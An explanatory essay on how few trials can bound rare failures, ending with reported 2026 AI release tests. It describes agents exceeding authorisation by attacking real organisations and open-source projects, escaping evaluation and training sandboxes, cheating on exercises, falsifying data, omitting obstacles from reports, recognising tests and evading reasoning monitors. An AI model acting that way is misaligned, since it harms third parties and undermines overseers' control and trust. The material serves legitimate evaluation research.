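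Cohen has proposed an agent that is intelligent but has no reason to plan far ahead. It works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward during the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. Testing such an agent does not pose the same dilemma, because escaping would gain it nothing it cares about. But the guarantee comes from the design, so a tester who sees only the agent's behaviour cannot confirm that its goals end with the episode. Cohen acknowledges that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

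Systems that imitate people are another possible exception. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that regulators can treat them differently from long-term planners. One reader agreed with that conclusion but objected to part of the reasoning, writing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity because none has been able to. If so, imitating human conduct is safe only as long as the imitator has no more power than a human.

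Language models have features of both categories. In the interview, Cohen said that they were technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones, and that their ability came mainly from imitating human text. A developer who claims the exception for imitators would therefore have to show that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning has not given the model long-term goals. A model that had acquired such goals would have a reason to hide them during tests.

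## Ways to need fewer trials and what each assumes

With no other evidence, it takes about 300,000 clean shifts to show that the controller explodes in fewer than one shift in 100,000. Developers who can't run that many need other information, such as where failures happen or what would stop one, and they have to justify that information as well as the test results.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

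Suppose the plant's cooling weakens in one shift in 10,000. In a simulator, a tester can make it weaken in one shift in ten, 1,000 times more often than in use. Counting explosions directly would then greatly overstate the risk, so the tester gives each trial a weight, as in the earlier uses of importance sampling for old records and for several plants at once:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

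Here p(x) is the probability of condition x in use, q(x) is its probability in the tests, and cᵢ is 1 if trial i ends in an explosion and 0 otherwise. A shift with weakened cooling has a weight of about 1/1,000, which cancels the oversampling.

Suppose the tester runs 10,000 simulated shifts, 1,000 of them with weakened cooling, and 50 of those 1,000 end in an explosion. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or five explosions per million shifts. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the estimate is accurate to about 14%. The tester would have to run ten million ordinary shifts to see 50 explosions.

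The reduction in trials is just as large when testing produces no explosions. If explosions happen only when the cooling is weak, keeping them to one in 100,000 shifts means that at most one in ten shifts with weak cooling can end in an explosion. About 30 weak-cooling shifts without an explosion are enough to show this at 95% confidence, and the tester gets them from 300 simulated shifts instead of 300,000. The other 270 shifts, taken alone, show only that fewer than about 1% of shifts with normal cooling end in an explosion, so the reduction depends on the assumption that normal cooling is safe.

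If that assumption is wrong, the result can be a precise underestimate. Suppose the vent valve also sticks in one shift in 20,000, which always causes an explosion. The true rate is then 55 per million shifts. If the simulator leaves this fault out, the estimate still settles at five per million, and more trials only make the wrong figure look more certain.

A common precaution is to draw only a share α of the trials from the dangerous conditions and the rest from ordinary use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture because no weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 1.11 when α = 0.1. The estimate is correct on average but too low most of the time. With 10,000 trials in total, there is a 64% chance that the valve never sticks in the ordinary-use trials, and the tester again reports about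 five per million. If it sticks once, that single explosion adds 111 per million.

Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper limit that is valid wherever the failures lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate and V the variance of the weighted results. For the test with 50 explosions and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 5, 2 and 956 per million. The limit is therefore about one in 1,000, which is worse than the three in 10,000 that 10,000 clean ordinary shifts would support.

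The last term is so large because it allows for explosions in conditions not yet tested. A different formula could reduce it but not remove it. The 1,000-fold reduction in trials came entirely from knowing where the explosions happen. If a fault appears only in ordinary conditions, in a fraction p of shifts, ruling it out takes about 3/((1 − α)p) trials by the rule of three. For p = 1/100,000 and α = 0.1, that is 333,000 trials, slightly more than without importance sampling.

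The method of Dietrich and colleagues is more useful for measuring a failure rate that is not extremely small. In one experiment, a car has to brake behind another without hitting it. They calculated which starting distances and speeds were safe assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. They used a statistical model to choose starting conditions near the boundary between safe runs and collisions, and oversampled the region where it predicted collisions. Bringing their upper limit on the collision rate ten times closer to the true rate took about ten times as many trials, compared with about 100 times as many for ordinary random testing.

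DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* reports lower variance and tighter limits in a second experiment, which used a drone. DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the researchers, adds that such a limit depends on a realistic simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions. A simulator that doesn't model sticking valves does not meet the first requirement.

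### Checking many claims with one set of trials

Testers can also save trials by checking several claims about one controller on the same shifts. If 1,000 claims each limit a different kind of failure to one in 100,000 shifts, testing each separately takes 300 million shifts. Testing them all on the same shifts takes about 990,000, with at most a 5% chance that any false claim passes. The number of shifts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

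*Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) extends this to infinite sets of claims, such as "the temperature stays below T" for every possible T. The number of trials depends on the VC dimension of the set of claims, not on the size or complexity of the system. The trials must still be random samples from the conditions of use, and testers must choose the set of claims before they see the results. The method does not reduce the number of trials needed for a single claim about a rare failure.

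### Searching for failures

If a tester only wants to know whether a controller can fail, it makes sense to start with the conditions where failure seems most likely. Those conditions are hard to find when the controller almost never fails.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) solved this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often during training. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent failed.

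The experiments covered five agents in each of two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a car and fails if it hits a wall. Random testing took a median of about 1,000 trials to find a failure, while the guided search took five. In the second, an agent keeps a humanoid body standing, and the guided search lowered the median from 110,000 trials to 33. The median per-agent reduction in trials was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for standing.

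Training the humanoid agent took just under 300,000 trials. A random test with as many trials would have had less than a 95% chance of finding a failure. It would also have taken days, since random testing needed 77 hours on average to find one. The guided search needed six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues then used the predictor for importance sampling. The most efficient test samples each condition in proportion to how often it normally occurs times the square root of its failure probability. A condition with a 1% chance of failure should come up a tenth as often as an equally common one that always causes failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability with 95% confidence, they needed 750 trials instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

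These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. If the predictor gives a low score to conditions that cause failures, a short test will usually miss them and underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, which at most doubles the number of trials.

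The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, shows how this can go wrong. It usually worked better than random testing for the humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to cope with all of those conditions. That agent could still fail from other conditions, which the search would never have tried.

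Later methods differ mainly in what guides the search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes searches guided by a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. For the plant, this could be the highest temperature in a shift. The search can then learn from shifts without an explosion, but only about dangers that the measure reflects. If the vent valve sticks shut, the temperature may look normal until the reaction is out of control. The 2026 method of Dietrich and colleagues instead searches where its statistical model is least certain, and makes some random choices in case the model is wrong.

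If a search finds one explosion, that disproves the claim that the controller never causes any, at least in the simulator, whereas a clean record can't prove it. Engineers still have to confirm that the real plant can reach the same conditions. The explosion also doesn't show how often those conditions occur, and they may be too rare to matter in practice.

An unsuccessful search can't put a limit on the failure probability unless the tester knows how likely the searcher is to find faults. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can miss a behaviour because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck on an inferior solution. Testers could measure how often a searcher misses faults by planting known ones. If it finds all of 59 planted faults, they can claim with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of faults like these,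 so a controller with such a fault would have at most a 5% chance of surviving the search. But finding planted faults such as a wrong temperature threshold is little evidence that the searcher would find a fault that appears only after a secret 40-digit code.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A language model that answers billions of questions will receive some that no test included. Jones and colleagues try to use a much smaller sample to predict how the model will respond to the worst of them.

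They use more information than a count of failures. If a model refuses a dangerous request 100 times, the count is zero whether its chance of complying is one in 1,000 or one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability p that a given request produces the harmful output, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. One method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

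Suppose the harmful output has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ for the worst 1% of requests, and at least 10⁻⁶ for the worst 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or three in 100,000, and the worst in a million about three in 1,000.

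Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

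They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each request gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no individual request is very dangerous, because small risks add up over many requests. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size could lead a developer to expect one incident in ten years instead of two a year.

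Forecasting reduces the number of requests a tester needs, but each request can still take a lot of work. A tester who sees only answers needs about a million runs to observe a probability of one in a million. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of a particular answer, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per request, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half. A tester can't read the probability that a whole shift will end in an explosion directly from a plant controller's outputs.

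Forecasting from fewer trials assumes that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues tested this assumption with samples up to 1,000 times larger than those used for the forecast. They expect it to hold for billions of requests, about a million times as many as in a 1,000-request test. That extrapolation is much shorter than the one from debugging records to flight software, but it can fail for the same reason: the rarest failures may have a different cause from the ones that determine the line.

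If one request in ten million contains a code word that always produces the harmful output, a test with 1,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of including the word. If the test misses the word, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, are the same as for a model without this fault. The forecasts also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their requests in response to the model, and leave such shifts to later work.

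Less accurate forecasts can still help testers decide where to search. In one experiment, a tester could generate attacks with either a cheaper model or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts from a small sample picked the more effective choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

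### Proving that a system is safe

A formal proof can replace trials altogether for some claims. An engineer might prove from the controller's code that it cuts the heating power whenever the measured temperature exceeds 350°F. The proof covers all 10⁴⁰ combinations of sensor readings, including those no test would reach.

But the engineer wants to claim that the reactor doesn't explode. Deriving that from the proof requires a model of the plant in which the thermometer is accurate, the heater responds to commands, and the reactor cools down once the heater is off. The last assumption is false if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. An engineer could include the reaction in the model, but at T2 the model would have left out the second, more violent reaction, because the company didn't know about it. The specification can also be wrong, for example if 350°F is too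 hot for a new recipe.

Researchers disagree about how much this limits proofs of AI safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued that provable guarantees are the only way to control very capable AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as a Python program, and a proof showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof covers only the extracted program, so a developer would have to use it in place of the network or show that the two always agree.

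Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal errors, but this did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

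He makes a similar argument about DNA synthesis machines. Proving that a new sequence is harmless, he writes, would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Another critical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this is a substitute for work on AI safety.

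One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than some proposals make. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and the proof does not require a model of the human body. In his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepts most of the specific criticisms but not the conclusion. He expects more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. An adversary can search for inputs that random tests miss, which makes a proof for all inputs more valuable.

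Much of the disagreement is therefore about which claims to prove. One could plausibly prove that a synthesiser checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list, or harmless-looking pieces that somebody joins together later. Dickson's objection applies fully to the claim that the machine will never contribute to harm. For the plant, a proof about the controller's code can replace testing that code on rare inputs, but engineers still have to test the thermometer, the heater and the chemistry.

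### Adding a simple independent safeguard

Engineers can also accept that the controller may fail and add a separate device to prevent an accident. Suppose a shut-off with its own thermometer floods the reactor with cold water when the temperature gets too high. An explosion then requires both the controller and the shut-off to fail.

Multiplying the two devices' failure probabilities can badly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose 1% of shifts are difficult, and each device fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Each then fails in one shift in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million shifts. But even if the devices fail independently within the difficult shifts, both fail in 1% of those, or one shift in 10,000 overall. The attempt to combine several versions of a flight program failed for the same reason.

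Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid it by making a different claim about the second device. They suppose that it is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random occasion, and p_B the probability that the safeguard is imperfect. They assume the worst about an imperfect safeguard, namely that it fails whenever the main system does. Then

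P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and safeguard is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because whether the shut-off is perfect does not vary from shift to shift. A difficult shift makes the controller more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the shut-off's design contains a fault.

The idea grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. A second, much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. Some pacemakers similarly have a purely electronic safety core behind more complex software.

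For the chemical plant, 3,000 shifts in which the shut-off never has to act support a p_A below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If engineers put the chance of a fault in the shut-off at 1%, multiplying the two figures gives one in 100,000. A single plant could complete this test in less than three years instead of 274.

The engineers' 1% estimate takes the place of 297,000 shifts of testing, so it needs strong evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that experts trust, a proof that the safeguard meets it, and tests without a single failure. One failure disproves the claim that the safeguard is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace the safeguard. The proof alone is not enough, because a safeguard can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong.

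The calculation also leaves out causes that affect both devices. If both rely on the same thermometer, one fault can disable them together. Both could also have the wrong temperature limit because the engineers misunderstood the reaction. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' overall probabilities for the two events. They think a C as low as one in ten million could be plausible, but suggest one in 100,000. The higher figure is also meant to cover any connection between the assessors' beliefs about the two devices, since an unexpected failure of one may raise doubts about the engineers' understanding of both. With this C, the plant's total is two in 100,000, twice its limit. More testing of the controller cannot bring it below one in 100,000, because C alone is already that large.

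In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood later applied the argument to computers that must respond before a deadline. If the main system misses a deadline once in 10,000 hours and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both miss the same deadline at most once in a million hours on average. They argue that for timing, assessors can judge the two probabilities independently, though both devices would still fail if the deadline itself were too late for stable flight. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also apply it to a safeguard that is only "quasi-perfect". They maintain that in general an assessor's beliefs about the two devices will not be independent.

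A correct average may not show that the risk is concentrated. The 1% is the doubt about whether the design works, not the share of occasions on which the shut-off fails. If a hundred plants use the same shut-off, there is a 99% chance that it prevents every explosion the controller would cause. In the worst case the formula allows, there is a 1% chance that it prevents none, and each plant explodes about once a year. The average across all the plants combined is still about one explosion a year.

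The product still holds if a learned controller looks for ways around the safeguard, because the formula already assumes that an imperfect safeguard fails whenever it is needed. The argument fails if the controller can disable a perfect safeguard, for example by changing the shut-off's temperature limit over a shared network. Engineers can prevent this by giving the shut-off its own wiring. Such a device is harder to build for an agent that writes software or answers questions, because no single quantity like temperature shows when to stop it.

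## What release tests of AI models have supported and missed

Agents that write software have no simple shut-off of this kind, so their developers rely heavily on testing them before release. Several tests carried out in 2026 have published counts, so readers can check what kind of claim each test supports.

### 122 runs of a hacking exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, had seven models attempt a cybersecurity challenge that required breaking into a simulated network and finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer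 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Incidents occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval assumes the runs were independent trials of a single system, but they covered seven models. Nine of the ten incidents occurred in 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (interval 11% to 35%). The tenth occurred in one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. Nine runs without an incident are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

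The runs also influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one sustained line of activity. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten independent failures would, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

The 8.2% was measured under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI writes that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The figure has little bearing on a public chatbot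 asked to tidy up a spreadsheet and is more relevant to an unfiltered model that a laboratory leaves working on a hard problem overnight.

AISI was measuring what the models could do and learned of their behaviour almost by accident. It reviewed all the runs only after its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and until the audit is finished, nobody can assume the earlier runs were free of it.

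More common failures are easier to measure. AISI also counted how often models cheat on hacking exercises, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. That is a rate of 14.1%, with an interval of about 11% to 17.5%. The other four models cheated in 7.8% to 12.6% of runs. A few hundred runs are enough to measure a failure this frequent, at least within these exercises.

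### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor

After the July incident, AISI built a test for the behaviour it had found. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a second AI model to simulate the agent's entire environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real network. Most runs began partway through a difficult hacking exercise, after many failed attempts, with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. They recorded whether the agent attacked open-source projects outside the exercise.

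The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, or about 500 runs per model if they used every scenario. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never completed one.

If all 500 runs per model were independent, the intervals would be about 25% to 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.5% to 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the five runs of each scenario are probably not independent. If they always had the same result, the effective sample would be 100 runs per model, and the intervals would widen to 21–39% and 3–13%. These still do not overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

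The attack rate depends heavily on details of the test. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early trials, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, it requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, which a human supervisor might have refused. But some runs used up their budget while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs could have produced more attacks.

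An earlier version of the test gave a much lower figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, reports that AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, among other changes, and the rate rose to 29%. This increase is much larger than random variation would produce, since the statistical interval around the earlier figure is only 9.5% to 15%.

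AISI made these changes because it suspected that GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation. Recognising it may have made the model behave worse, since it sometimes justified an attack by writing that the target was not real. If the model attacks only simulated targets, 29% overstates the danger. But Souly and colleagues also found runs in which it attacked a target it had earlier described as likely to be real. In one case it dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it counted only 63 characters. A model that makes such errors could also mistake a real target for a simulated one.

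### How a system card arrives at "better aligned"

OpenAI claims in the system card that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it stays more reliably within what its users and developers want. In one supporting test, which resembles AISI's, the agent works on a hacking problem that is extremely hard or impossible, with an easier target nearby that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

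The two tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. In AISI's scenarios, the newer model attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as the older one, while in OpenAI's, only the older one did. Both results may be correct. "Better aligned" is a claim about an average over many situations, and which model has the better average can depend on how much weight each situation gets. Running either test another 10,000 times would therefore not settle which model is better aligned.

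OpenAI's broadest evidence is a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' records, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A monitoring model graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and the tasks were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

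The 34 flags imply a rate for GPT-6 Astra of between 0.04% and 0.09% of tasks. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below about one in 18,000 tasks, so there could still be as many as 55 in a million tasks.

These limits apply to OpenAI's internal coding work as graded by that monitor. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users. Because the models wrote only the final turn, the simulation would probably miss misbehaviour that builds up over a conversation. The simulation was also imperfect, since a judge that had to pick the genuine record from a pair chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, and perfect imitation would give 50%.

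The monitor may also have missed more of the newer model's misbehaviour, because it relies partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour there than earlier models did. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor caught 80% of the older model's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of the newer one's. The true counts would be about 91 and 85, and the improvement would almost disappear. The actual drop in the monitor's accuracy may be much smaller, since OpenAI's evidence that the model can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so.

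Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20,000 further runs, where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, it falsified none. On the count alone, that result supports an upper limit of one in 6,700 on the falsification rate under those instructions. Apollo still declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one.

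Nearly all the support for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore comes from trials. OpenAI describes the prevalence of misbehaviour in its coding simulation as very low, which fits the level-3 flags, although 13.6% of tasks received a milder flag. But a general rating such as "low risk" covers all the model's uses, so someone also has to judge how those uses compare with the simulated ones and how many of the remaining failures the safeguards would stop. OpenAI added filters and monitors for internal and external use, and a week after the release it revised the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

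Claims about average harm need the fewest of these extra judgements, provided they stay close to the tested tasks. In a set of deliberately difficult office tasks, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. With the default instructions on when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. For less frequent outcomes, a measured rate of zero can mean little. GPT-6 Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without those instructions and 0.3% with them, but the instructions are meant to make the model more careful, so the increase is probably chance.

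### A release that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company abandoned the plan after internal tests found that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was weak at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued projects without asking for permission, and that it relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

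Tests are well suited to rejecting a model, because rejection takes much less evidence than approval. Suppose a model may exceed its authorisation in at most 1% of tasks. Five violations in 100 tasks would be enough to reject it, since a model that just met this standard would produce five or more in only about one in 300 such tests. Approving it would take about 300 tasks without a violation. The rejection also remains sound if the test covers only a small part of the model's future use, as long as that part matters.

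Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card, which reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that these changes make each score weaker evidence, so equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to quantify because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

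If developers used an earlier version's test failures to correct a model, and the later version passes the same tests, that result would mainly show that the model no longer fails in known ways. Estimating its failure rate would require new tests.

### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. This happened during evaluations in which a misconfiguration had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports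 further cases that two independent testers, including AISI, made public in early August.

Cohen and colleagues had warned that a test might be dangerous if it gave a long-term planner a real chance to escape control. The 2026 incidents required only ordinary persistence at a hard task and an open route to the outside, not a long-term planner. AISI concluded that the agents in its runs were trying to complete the challenge they had been given, and that deceiving people was a by-product.

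The risk that a model will act against outsiders during a test limits how many trials a tester can responsibly run. If 8% of runs led to such action, 300,000 runs under the same conditions would include about 24,000 of them. Large test programmes therefore need strong isolation, which usually makes a test less like real use. In response to its incident, AISI tightened control of internet access and added monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its September comparison was entirely simulated, which protected real maintainers but introduced the problem of models recognising the simulation.

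Training poses the same danger. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg, resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

### Too few long trials

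Many agents now work on a single task for hours, but few tests are that long. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its collection last 16 hours or more. The interval around its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A perfect score on the five long tasks would show only that a model completes more than about 55% of similar tasks. Repeating those five would reduce the noise in each result but would not add new kinds of task.

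AISI's hardest hacking exercise, Zero Energy, shows what long trials can cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At the GPT-6.2 Astra figures, 3,000 runs without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, would take about 46,000 hours and cost about $500,000. Bounding it at one in 100,000 would cost about $50 million. A large company could afford either and run the trials in parallel. It would be harder to design enough different 15-hour tasks and check what the agent did in each.

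Testers can shorten long trials by starting them in the middle, as AISI did in September when it began each run with a summary of earlier work. This saves most of the running time but assumes that an agent reading a summary of 20 failed attempts behaves like one that made them. The length of the test can also change the result. AISI reports on its blog that raising the usual limits on computation changes the ability it measures, so a model that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one.

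Outside evaluators rarely have much time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology. OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio examine GPT-6 Astra for five business days, but it got only four, spread over six calendar days. In six calendar days, one machine could finish three Zero Energy runs of GPT-6 Astra's median length. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

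### What short tests establish

A dozen runs are enough to support some claims. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the simulation, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least about 78% of the time under the test conditions. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and left the network without human defenders. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the results apply to a network that an attacker has already partly entered.

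Barnett and Thiergart (2024) anticipated this pattern in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since a success proves that the model can do the task, and that with enough effort tests can assess some risks of misuse. But tests cannot establish an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong instructions or too small a budget. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will be able to do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that testing is valuable but should not be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe.

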